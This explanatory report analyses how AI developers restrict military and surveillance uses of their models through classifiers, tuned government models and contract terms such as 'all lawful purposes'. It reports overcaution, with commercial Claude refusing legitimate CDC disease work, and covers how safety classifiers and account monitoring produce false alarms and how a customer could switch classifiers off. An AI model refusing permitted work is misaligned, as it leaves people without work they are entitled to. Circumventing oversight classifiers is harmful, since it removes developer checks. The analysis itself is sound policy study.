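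Even perfect knowledge of a user's intentions wouldn't be enough to prevent surveillance. The US District Court for the Northern District of California, describing emails between Amodei and Michael, noted Anthropic's concern that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". A surveillance system can also result from many requests by officials who each had a limited and legitimate aim.

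The other hard case is a model that ranks targets for a human to approve. Suppose it lists 300 targets and an officer spends ten seconds approving each one. In a statement quoted by the financial site Finviz, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell denied that the Pentagon wants autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". The officer is involved here, but may not have time in ten seconds to do more than trust the model.

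Whether the officer exercised any judgement depends on what evidence was on the screen, how often the officer rejected a target, and what happened when the officer was unsure. The model produces its ranking before any of this happens, so it can't base a refusal on it. The model might produce an identical list for a team that spends an hour on each target.

A developer could train the model to refuse all ranking of targets. That would probably stop most of the forbidden use, along with uses the ban wasn't meant to cover, and a military customer would have good reason to buy a different model. Anthropic also objected that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. A classifier that checks requests for forbidden content can't resolve that objection, because a permissible request may still get a wrong answer.

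### Finding 100 forbidden requests in a million

Even for content bans, most alarms can be false when forbidden requests are rare. In a hypothetical example, a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are forbidden. Its classifier detects 95% of the forbidden requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones.

The classifier catches 95 of the 100. It also flags 0.5% of the other 999,900, which is about 5,000 harmless requests. Of roughly 5,095 flags, only 95 are correct, or just under 1.9%. In general, if b is the share of requests that are forbidden, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then

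share of flags that are correct = d × b ÷ (d × b + f × (1 − b))

The next table changes one number at a time and keeps detection at 95%.

| Forbidden requests per million | False alarm rate | Forbidden requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5% | 95 | about 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 95 | about 500 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 9,500 | 4,950 | 66% |
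| 1 | 0.5% | about 1 | about 5,000 | 0.02% |

A developer can accept a low share of correct flags if a flag leads only to a declined answer or a weaker model. In the first row, 99.5% of harmless users notice nothing. But it would be reckless to close an account or accuse a customer of breaking a contract based on a single flag, because the accusation would be wrong more than 98% of the time.

Human review helps if the developer can read the text. Reviewing 5,095 flags at three minutes each would take one person about 255 hours, or more than six weeks of full-time work. Suppose the reviewer correctly confirms 90% of the forbidden requests and wrongly confirms 2% of the harmless ones. That leaves about 86 correct accusations and 100 false ones, which is much better but still not good enough to act on automatically. Review also usually happens too late to stop the answer. And the purpose of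 a request to summarise someone's records is as hard for a human to determine as it is for the software.

Counting all the flags on an account can help more. Suppose the million requests come from about 10,000 accounts that send 100 each, and two more accounts send 50 forbidden requests each. An ordinary account would get half a false flag on average, and each of the two would get about 47 flags. If false alarms are spread evenly across accounts, sending every account with ten or more flags to a reviewer would catch both and almost no others.

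In practice, false flags aren't spread evenly across accounts. If a toxicologist's harmless questions each have a 10% chance of being flagged, that account will average ten flags per 100 questions too. Adding up flags by account also doesn't help if the 100 forbidden requests come from 100 different people. The problem is more basic for surveillance, because the developer can't learn whether the agency had legal authority by adding up 50 million low scores.

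Anthropic has used this kind of evidence in biology. In September 2026, it described five cases in which it had blocked users (McPhillips, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*). One researcher had wanted help with a grant proposal to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and more dangerous. Research like this can also help scientists develop vaccines (Fox Business, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*). Anthropic didn't know whether any of the researchers wanted to make a weapon (Tom's Guide, *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*). It blocked them because they had got around its regional restrictions and hidden the purpose of their work. Anthropic based this judgement on the users' conduct over time, and no single prompt could have supported it.

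### The refusals at the CDC

Commercial Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which shows why a customer might ask for a model with fewer restrictions. The agency studies dangerous diseases, so its normal work includes subjects that can trigger refusals in a general-purpose model. In its emails with the Department of War, Anthropic described the issue as "almost resolved".

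*Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, Parloff's (2026) live account of the hearing on 30 July, reports that the government's lawyer later cited the incident as an example of the department's fear that a guardrail will make a permitted use fail when lives could be at risk. Judge Rita Lin pointed out that the CDC had been using the commercial model, and the lawyer answered that there had still been a guardrail.

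The incident shows that a guardrail designed for the public can stop an official from doing legitimate work, but it is poor evidence that Anthropic would sabotage a customer. The court found nothing in the record to suggest that the CDC thought the limits were malicious or even negligent, or that it was unhappy with how Anthropic handled them.

Base rates also support the CDC's complaint. If only one in a million of an agency's requests were forbidden, the invented classifier above would raise about 5,000 false alarms for each forbidden request it caught. The real false alarm rate would probably be higher, because questions about pathogens would make up a much larger share of the agency's traffic than of the public's.

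The department's lawyer also worried that a supplier might add guardrails to a new version without telling the customer. Anthropic's launch of Fable 5 with safeguards that users couldn't see gives this worry some support. In an apology quoted by Willison (2026), the company explained that it could target hidden safeguards more narrowly and ship them sooner, whereas visible ones had to withstand users probing them. It called this "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to show users whenever a request was flagged. The episode involved a commercial product, not Claude Gov, but a customer planning a military operation would reasonably want to know about every such safeguard in advance.

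### Models tuned for government users

One answer is to build a separate model. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* says these models "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and better understand intelligence documents and important languages. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) quotes Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, as saying the company used "real-world feedback" from these customers.

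The case for doing this is strong where users are vetted and their ordinary work looks alarming. An intelligence analyst who pastes in a secret document is usually doing their job, but a member of the public who does the same may be handling a leak, and a general model has to use one standard for both. A refusal can also do harm if the analyst needs an answer quickly. Developers already make similar allowances outside government. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards, the looser of which are for vetted people and organisations.

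The case against making the model refuse less for vetted users is that the developer learns from vetting who the users are, but not what they will do. An official with a security clearance can still abuse it, and the official's superiors may themselves ask for the forbidden use. If the developer can't monitor the network, reducing refusals weakens the only protection that doesn't depend on the customer.

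Training a model to accept secret documents more often might also make it accept things the developer still wants it to refuse, just as training a model to refuse harmful requests can make it refuse harmless ones. Anthropic says that Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as its other models, but its announcement gives no refusal rates, so an outsider can't tell how precise the tuning was. Newer models aren't automatically better at this. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than the older Opus 5 did, which is a problem where many requests come with a claim of authority.

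Changing the classifiers for each customer is more precise than changing the model's weights. The developer can loosen the rules on pathogens for a public health agency, keep the rules on everything else, and reverse the decision if it goes badly. This might have been enough for the CDC. But on a classified network, the customer's side would run the classifiers and could presumably switch them off.

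## What "all lawful purposes" permits

Software can't determine whether an agency had legal authority for a search, or whether an officer really thought about a target before approving it, so a developer relies heavily on its contract's wording to limit surveillance and weapons uses. Since January 2026, the Department of War has wanted every supplier to accept the same wording, which lets the department use a model for any lawful purpose. OpenAI agreed with some limits attached, and believes its contract gives better guarantees than Anthropic's original one. Anthropic refused because it thought the law allowed some of the uses it wanted to forbid.

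### From the January memorandum to the contracts

The Department of War (2026) set out the policy in an AI strategy that Hegseth signed on 9 January. He wrote that the department must use "models free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also told officials to bring existing AI policy into line with the strategy, and set up a monthly board with power to waive requirements that don't come from statute. Many of the limits on military AI in the United States are set by policy rather than statute, so the department was making the rules it asked suppliers to rely on easier to change.

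The clause has reasonable arguments in its favor. Voters and Congress can change the law on surveillance or weapons, but they have no say in a company's usage policy. Without it, a department with several suppliers would also have to train its staff on each supplier's restrictions. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a department official who placed responsibility for lawful use on "the human operator and the chain of command", not on the software.

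Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He still wanted two exceptions, both covering uses that may be legal. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. Amodei also thought that fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved, might one day be essential, but that current models were too unreliable to run them.

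The next table compares how three sets of terms would apply to five uses. The last column covers only the wording OpenAI has published, not its safety software.

| Use | Anthropic's two bans | "Any lawful use" alone | OpenAI's published wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profiling millions of Americans from bought records | Forbidden | Mostly allowed | Unclear in February; forbidden since 2 March if deliberate |
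| Tracking one American through bought records | Probably allowed, because it isn't mass surveillance | Mostly allowed | Forbidden since 2 March if deliberate |
| Collecting far more about Americans than the official intended | Forbidden if it amounts to mass surveillance | Depends on the rules for handling the data | Probably allowed, because it isn't intentional |
| Choosing and attacking targets with no human involved, after senior officials approve the weapon | Forbidden | Allowed | Probably allowed |
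| Ranking targets for an officer who approves each one | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

In June, President Trump extended the policy to the whole national security apparatus. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that military personnel depend on. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes the memorandum as ordering agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit government use. The memorandum's text is less direct, ordering terminations where a company has repeatedly acted against its policies, which don't mention usage restrictions.

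Read literally, the June memorandum may conflict more with OpenAI's safeguards than with Anthropic's bans, because OpenAI's classifiers can block a use, while Anthropic's bans relied on a promise it couldn't enforce. OpenAI could answer that the memorandum covers only interference "without Federal Government knowledge and approval", and that the department knew about the classifiers when it signed. The grammar makes it unclear whether that phrase applies to preventing use or only to modifying the system.

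### The weapons clause and Directive 3000.09

OpenAI's published contract language starts by allowing the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes". It then forbids using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons", but only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If no such rule requires human control of a particular weapon, the clause doesn't forbid the system from directing it independently.

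For other high-stakes decisions, the clause likewise covers only those that already need a human's approval under the same laws and policies. OpenAI, however, describes its red line as no high-stakes automated decisions at all.

*All Lawful Use* (2026), a guest essay by anonymous writers on the blog Astral Codex Ten, found general law on the use of armed force but no statute specifically on autonomous weapons. The main rule on these weapons is an internal Department of Defense directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected.

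The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Trained operators must have clear procedures for switching functions off. The department must test each system in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. A weapon that can't complete an attack within the intended time and area must stop or prompt the operator for more input.

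Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before anyone uses them in the field. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for policy are two of the three both times. The third is the under secretary for research for the first approval and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Lawyers must separately check that the weapon complies with domestic and international law.

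But none of this is a ban. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) makes the same point about lethal autonomous weapons and notes that many news reports have got this wrong. According to the Congressional Research Service's account of the Anthropic dispute (2026), a person can exercise human judgement by assessing the surroundings and deciding to deploy the weapon, which may then operate without manual control.

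The US government has called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons and even between functions of the same weapon. The department decides what is appropriate for its own weapons.

Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior review, and neither do human-supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed ship against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need, though the department must notify Congress. The directive doesn't cover cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles or systems that aren't weapons.

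Suppose the department wants OpenAI's model to choose targets over a radio link for a group of armed drones. Senior officials review the design, approve its testing and decide that an officer who picks the time and area of the attack has exercised appropriate judgement. No law or policy then requires a human to control each strike, so OpenAI's weapons clause wouldn't apply.

A lawyer might argue that the clause must forbid something, because courts try not to read contract terms as having no effect. "Human control" would then probably mean the directive's standard of human judgement, and the approved drones would meet it. Anthropic's ban would cover these drones no matter who approved them.

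It is also unclear what counts as an autonomous weapon when software performs most of the functions. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software should count as a weapon system in its own right if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. If such software doesn't count, the department could treat a model in a data centre as an unarmed analysis tool even though drones act on its output. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that the military already has weapons that are capable of full autonomy and are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy.

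It is also unclear how closely the department follows its own rules. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) covers an October report by a congressional watchdog, whose survey included projects on target recognition. Officials said that AI projects, including weapons, don't always closely follow the department's AI guidelines. OpenAI's clause relies on the department to apply Directive 3000.09 properly, and that directive requires weapons to comply with the department's AI principles. The officials' statements aren't evidence, however, that anyone has fielded an illegal weapon.

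### The surveillance clauses

Under OpenAI's February wording on surveillance, the department must follow the Fourth Amendment, two statutes, an executive order and its own directives when it handles private information. The wording also forbids "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities".

"Unconstrained" sets a weak limit, because a programme that monitored ten million people but deleted the results after five years would have a constraint. "Private information" may not include records that anyone can buy from a data broker. The final phrase refers back to existing law, so it is hard to think of a lawful surveillance programme that the sentence would forbid.

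The February text also forbids domestic law enforcement uses, but it again exempts any use the law permits. The applicable law includes the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the military as police.

The language OpenAI announced on 2 March is much stronger. Under it, "the AI system shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. The department also states that it understands this to prohibit deliberate tracking or monitoring, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

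The addition addresses Amodei's main example. *All Lawful Use* had warned that the government could buy records in bulk and have an AI give each citizen a "presumed loyalty" score, and it found nothing in OpenAI's contract to prevent that. The addition appears to prevent it. It is also broader than Anthropic's ban in one respect. Because it doesn't include the word "mass", it would prohibit deliberately tracking even a single American.

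The new language begins "Consistent with applicable laws" and names several. The department could argue that it therefore bans only surveillance that those laws already prohibit. But then the reference to bought data would have almost no effect, because buying the data is mostly legal. The more natural reading is that the parties agreed to forbid something the law allows.

The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave a different gap. An official might ask the model to map a foreign suspect's contacts, and the model might collect the travel and messages of 5,000 Americans who had some distant connection to the suspect. The March language doesn't obviously cover this case, because the official didn't set out to monitor those Americans. Anthropic had raised this possibility in its emails with the department.

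A more familiar case is data that an agency obtains incidentally. As *All Lawful Use* explains, an agency that taps an undersea cable to find terrorists may also pick up the communications of millions of Americans. The agency can keep these and later search them for a particular person. That search may well be deliberate surveillance of Americans, even though the tapping isn't. The gap matters less because the National Security Agency does much of this work, and OpenAI's agreement excludes it and the department's other intelligence agencies.

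To prove a breach, OpenAI would need to show what an official meant to do. An official who typed in an American's name and asked for daily updates would struggle to deny intent. Intent would be much harder to prove if the same information came from a large search about something else.

### Whether these terms protect as well as a ban

OpenAI defends its agreement partly on its wording. The argument for the wording is roughly that the law already forbids the worst uses, the contract preserves today's law, both sides agree on what that law means, and OpenAI can leave if the department breaks it. If all of this were true, an outright ban would add very little.

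The law doesn't forbid fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI relies instead on its cloud deployment, safety software and contract, which it says together make such weapons impossible. *All Lawful Use* disputes this, because a model in the cloud could steer a connected weapon.

The argument that existing law limits use is stronger for surveillance. Agencies usually need a court's permission to target an American, and OpenAI says the department made clear in negotiations that it considers mass domestic surveillance illegal. The biggest exception was data that agencies buy. The contract language added in March covers such data, which makes it more like one of Anthropic's bans than a lawful-use clause.

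Congress may change the law. In 2026 a Senate panel approved rules on military AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Today, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). According to NOTUS, the Senate's defence bill would stop the military from using AI to decide on a nuclear launch, to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States, or to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The bill doesn't explain what that judgement involves, so the same vague standard could become law. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it.

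OpenAI says its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so a later change wouldn't loosen the limits. The published text only partly supports this. It gives a date for Directive 3000.09, 25 January 2023, but in a sentence about testing. The sentence about human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy", and the opening permission and the March language refer to applicable law, all without dates. The surveillance statutes are cited with the years 1947 and 1978, but these are part of their names. A lawyer who cites the 1978 act normally means the act as Congress has since amended it.

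OpenAI's head of national security partnerships said the company intended the clause to refer to the law at the time of signing. The expert consulted for *All Lawful Use* thought this was a very unusual reading and doubted that the permitted uses would stay the same if the law changed. Unpublished parts of the contract could settle the matter with a few words, such as "as in force on 27 February 2026", but OpenAI has published no such phrase.

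This could soon matter, because the White House ordered the department to update Directive 3000.09 by 3 September 2026 and to review it every year. No new version appears to be public. If the department dropped the requirement for senior approval, OpenAI could use the dated reference to insist on the 2023 testing standards, but the published text gives it much less basis for insisting on the old approval process. Even if the reference locked in the whole 2023 directive, that directive permits autonomous weapons. Horowitz told NOTUS that the update didn't worry him much, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but he thought Congress could usefully put the human role into law.

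The two sides may also disagree about what the existing rules mean. A department official told NOTUS that, under Directive 3000.09, "a human operator has always been in the loop". The Congressional Research Service says the directive's requirement for human judgement doesn't mean that an operator must be in the loop. The official may have been describing military practice. But if the department and Congress's researchers describe a public directive differently, the parties to a contract that relies on it can easily end up in a dispute.

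The US government has a long history of interpreting surveillance law in its own favour. *All Lawful Use* describes how a director of national intelligence, asked under oath whether the NSA collected any data on millions of Americans, answered no. Officials used "collecting" to mean searching the records, not gathering them. After the attacks of September 2001, President Bush's lawyers claimed that the president could authorise the mass collection of phone and internet records without warrants. The programme later moved under court supervision, and the government could describe it as lawful until Congress ended it.

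OpenAI's best protection against this is the department's written statement of what it understands the March limit to prohibit, which makes it harder for officials to claim later that the limit doesn't cover bought data. OpenAI will also join a working group of AI companies, cloud providers and department officials, which it expects to discuss privacy and national security. But the published text doesn't give that group, or anyone else, the power to settle a dispute about whether a use is lawful.

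OpenAI says it could terminate the agreement if the department breaks it, "as with any contract", but doesn't expect that to happen. Anthropic's flat bans relied on the same remedy but made a breach easier to prove. A developer enforcing a flat ban has to show what the customer did, while OpenAI's weapons clause also requires it to show that some law or policy required human control. In the earlier invented example, four steps with a 50% chance each gave about a 6% chance of a response to a breach. Adding a legal argument with the same odds would cut that to about 3%.

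Termination is also risky for the developer if the law is unclear. If OpenAI ended the contract over a use that a court later found lawful, OpenAI itself might be in breach. It would also have reason to fear retaliation, given what the department did to Anthropic after the two disagreed about terms.

On weapons, OpenAI's case therefore depends much more on its software than on its contract. The two can be compatible, because the clause sets out what the department "may" do with the system without promising that the system will do everything it is asked. If OpenAI's classifiers blocked a lawful strike, the department would still have permission to use the model for strikes, but the model would refuse. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, has suggested that the safeguards can block some lawful uses. *All Lawful Use* found it strange that the company didn't emphasise this or publish the term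 that guarantees it. If the department wanted to close the gap between its permission and the model's behaviour, it could ask for a model that hardly ever refuses.

### "Minimal refusal rates" in the contract papers

Documents released in September 2026 suggest that the department did ask. The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of contract papers through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit and reported on them in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The papers come from agreements that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million, and from later amendments.

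An amended version of OpenAI's contract, numbered P00003, required the company to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* quotes the definition, under which these models are "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed by OpenAI and the government on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI accepted the contents of an expanded P00003.

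OpenAI denies ever agreeing to this. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the released text seemed to be an earlier draft by the department, and that the department removed the wording after OpenAI rejected it. A department spokesperson said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". That statement is narrower than OpenAI's denial, because it would also be true if the phrase had been in a version that the parties later replaced.

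The government's lawyer gave conflicting answers about whether the document was the final agreement. The lawyer first confirmed that it was the signed version, but hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, told the reporters to disregard that answer. A few days later, the lawyer said it wasn't the final version and promised to provide the correct one, but gave no date. The records request covered only final documents, and nothing in the release was labeled a draft.

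It seems clear that the department wanted the language, since even OpenAI attributes it to the department. It is much less clear whether OpenAI accepted it. A clerical mistake is plausible in a release of several hundred pages, and OpenAI's denial is specific enough that the signed version, which neither side has published, could prove it false. The amendment of 27 February, which covers classified networks, has a section with the same heading about Mission Models, but the government blacked out all of its text.

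Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thinks the phrase probably refers to "little or no safeguards on the model being used". It could also mean that the model should rarely refuse legitimate work, as Anthropic intended with Claude Gov. The released wording doesn't distinguish wrongful refusals from correct ones, as a sensible contract would, so a model that refused to help with illegal surveillance would score worse than one that complied.

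OpenAI's public account mentions engineers working with the department, and the February amendment confirms this. The engineers may go to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. The amendment also has a section called "System Oversight", but the government redacted all of it. The section might contain OpenAI's rights over its safety software, or it could equally describe the department's own oversight of the system.

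Evans also told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflects OpenAI's red lines, including no use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". Evans left out two qualifications in the clause OpenAI published, which bans only directing such weapons "independently", and only where rules require human control. The redacted pages may include a simpler ban, but then it would be odd for OpenAI to have published the weaker one.

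### What Google and xAI accepted

Much less is known about the other two suppliers, Google and xAI, which both reached follow-up agreements to put their models on classified networks. xAI reportedly accepted no restrictions. OpenAI said it had asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company, but there is no public evidence that Google or xAI accepted them.

The released papers show that all four companies agreed to advise the department on its AI strategy, and that the department could brief them on military missions and threats. Google was to brief officials on how adversaries use AI and to run seminars on responsible AI. In 2025, Google dropped its own ban on using its AI for weapons and surveillance.

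None of the released Google or xAI documents has a "System Oversight" section like OpenAI's. The two companies may have negotiated less protection, but the missing section is weak evidence of that, because OpenAI's appears in an agreement for classified networks and the government hadn't yet released Google's or xAI's agreements of that kind. Neither company commented on its contracts to The Intercept. Hegseth's deadline for the standard language passed in July, so both companies' current terms presumably include "any lawful use", but any exceptions remain secret.

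### The clause for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the federal government, proposed a similar rule in March 2026. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would require contracting officers to insert a clause in contracts for AI capabilities. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* explains that a contractor would grant the government an irrevocable licence to use its AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". The clause would override conflicting commercial terms, including a developer's usage policy.

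The draft would have been especially hard on small contractors. Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have had to certify that the developer of the underlying model complied with the whole clause, even though it had only clicked "accept" on that developer's standard terms and couldn't negotiate them.

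GSA first planned to add the clause to its main purchasing schedule in March or April. GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* reports that GSA postponed this to a later update after industry asked for more time to comment.

On 17 June the GSA proposed a revised clause. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) describes it as covering government data that contractors process through large language models. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists a retreat from the sweeping licence among the new protections for contractors. Contractors would also get written notice and a chance to fix problems before the government could terminate a contract for cause. The revised clause was still a proposal in June, so civilian agencies had no general rule equivalent to Hegseth's.

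## When sales and competition loosen the rules

The Department of War's AI suppliers responded in different ways to its demand for an "any lawful use" clause. Each company had to weigh the department's business against the uses it would be allowing. Developers face the same choice whenever a valuable customer wants to do something their policies forbid, and since 2024 several have changed the policy.

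### When a developer would rather lose the customer

A ban is credible only if the developer would rather lose the customer than allow the forbidden use. A customer that expects the developer to give in can insist on that use.

The decision depends partly on what happens after a refusal. Let V be what the customer is worth to the developer, and R the harm to the developer from taking part in the forbidden use, such as lawsuits, a damaged reputation or staff who quit. Let W be how bad the developer thinks the use is, whoever supplies the model. Let s be the chance that the customer, if refused, moves to a rival that allows the use.

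A developer that gives in keeps V but bears both R and W. A developer that refuses has a chance s of losing V and seeing the use happen anyway. Otherwise the customer stays and accepts the ban. Refusing is the better choice when

R + (1 − s) × W > s × V

Here are some invented numbers, with R at 5 and W at 30. The ban holds where the second column is larger than the expected loss.

| Chance the customer moves to a rival | Harm avoided by refusing | Expected loss if the customer is worth 20 | Expected loss if the customer is worth 100 |
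|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32 | 2 | 10 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50 |
| 70% | 14 | 14 | 70 |
| 90% | 8 | 18 | 90 |
| 100% | 5 | 20 | 100 |

The developer gives in to a customer worth 20 only if the chance of losing that customer to a rival is above 70%, but for a customer worth 100 the threshold falls to about 27%. A developer that depends on a few large buyers will therefore have more trouble keeping its rules than one with thousands of small customers, even if both dislike the forbidden use equally.

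When a rival is certain to step in, a developer can't prevent the use by refusing, so prevention is no longer a reason to refuse. A developer that accepts this argument, that someone else will do it anyway, will refuse only if taking part would be worse for it than losing the customer. The argument is often overstated, since the rival's model may be worse or arrive later. But each developer that gives in makes it easier for the customer to replace the ones that haven't.

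Anthropic's position with the government weakened in this way within a few months. Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use*, reported that, according to officials, Claude was in some cases the only top-tier model cleared for top secret work. Contractors who disliked Anthropic's rules had few alternatives. In February 2026, Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors, and OpenAI reached its agreement for classified networks three days later. Hegseth was bargaining, though, and the changeover period of up to six months suggests that replacing Claude wasn't easy.

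A large buyer can also be worth much more than its own contract. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic feared that the government's full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", because defence contractors and other clients would leave too. A company that is suing has reason to give a high estimate of its losses, but even a much smaller figure would exceed $200 million, the maximum value of its agreement with the department.

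Hegseth threatened those measures before Anthropic gave its final answer, and the company still kept its two bans. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one. This is strong evidence that a developer would rather lose a customer than drop a rule. But Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions in the same negotiations. Perhaps it never thought they mattered much for a military customer, or perhaps it cared about them but wanted the contract more.

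### Four policies that changed

Between 2024 and early 2026, OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic all relaxed rules that had limited military or intelligence work.

| Developer and date | Before | After | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | No "weapons development" or "military and warfare" | No harm to oneself or others, with weapons as an example | Clearer rules, and room to discuss national security projects |
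| Meta, November 2024 | No military, warfare, nuclear or espionage uses of Llama | The same ban, with an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors | Global security and American leadership in AI |
| Google, February 2025 | A list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons and some surveillance | No such list; a commitment to human oversight and due diligence | Democracies should lead in a global competition over AI |
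| Anthropic, from 2024 | The general usage policy | Exceptions for selected agencies, first for foreign intelligence analysis and later for offensive cyber operations | Fitting the terms to each agency's mission and legal authority |

OpenAI came closer than the other companies to explaining why it changed its policy. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) compared the policy before and after 10 January. The old rule barred an army office from getting help with procurement orders simply because it belonged to an army, but the new rule would probably allow it.

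OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix first said the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply. In a later email, Felix added that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and that the update was meant to provide "clarity and the ability to have these discussions". Felix wouldn't say whether the new ban on harm covered all military use.

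That OpenAI did this for money is an inference. Two of the experts The Intercept consulted pointed to Microsoft, a major defence contractor that had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and resold its software, but the article cites no evidence that Microsoft asked for the change. The old ban may have had little effect anyway. The year before, OpenAI had declined to say whether it would enforce the ban, and custom chatbots on its service suggested that military staff were already using ChatGPT for paperwork.

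Meta kept its ban on military uses of Llama but exempted some users. NDTV quotes the policy as forbidding uses related to "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, [and] espionage", and reports that more than a dozen US agencies and contractors would get access to the Llama models. Deccan Herald's *Meta AI models to be now used for US military purposes* names Lockheed Martin, Booz Allen, Palantir and Anduril among the companies Meta was working with. These firms could already download Llama, and Meta could do little to stop them from using it, so the exemption mattered most to companies that took the licence seriously.

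Meta's president of global affairs gave the company's reasons in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024), arguing that responsible use of open models promotes global security and helps the United States in the race for AI leadership. Llama was free, so Meta wasn't protecting a licence fee. Although neither motive is documented, it may have wanted government users to adopt its models, or it may have wanted goodwill in Washington, especially as news had come out days earlier that Chinese military researchers had used Llama despite the ban.

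Google's pledge concerned its own conduct, not its customers'. The company adopted it in 2018, apparently in response to an employee revolt over Project Maven, a US defence project that used AI to identify military targets (Bicheno, 2025, *If you don’t like Google’s AI principles, well, it has others*). On 30 January 2025, Google's AI principles page still listed four kinds of application that the company would not pursue: weapons, surveillance, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and uses that violate international law (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025, *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*).

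Google removed the list on 4 February. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025), the new principles commit Google to "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms". These commitments cover how Google builds a product but don't rule out any product in advance.

In a blog post quoted by The Verge, Google cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and argued that companies and governments with democratic values should work together to support national security. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the change came weeks after Google chief executive Sundar Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration. The timing suggests a political motive but doesn't establish one. The Office of Senator Markey (2025) published a letter asking Google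 to explain its decision and say whether it already had AI products that could be considered weapons.

The history of the pledge also shows that the risk a developer takes by joining in a forbidden use can change. In 2018, Google risked losing engineers it needed. Some current and former employees objected again in 2025, according to the same letter, but this time Google went ahead.

Anthropic loosened its rules for some customers. Its *Expanding access to Claude for government* described the first exceptions, which let selected government agencies use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis. Its examples were fighting human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of military activity early enough for diplomats to act. The other restrictions stayed in place, including those on weapons, censorship and domestic surveillance listed in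 Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*.

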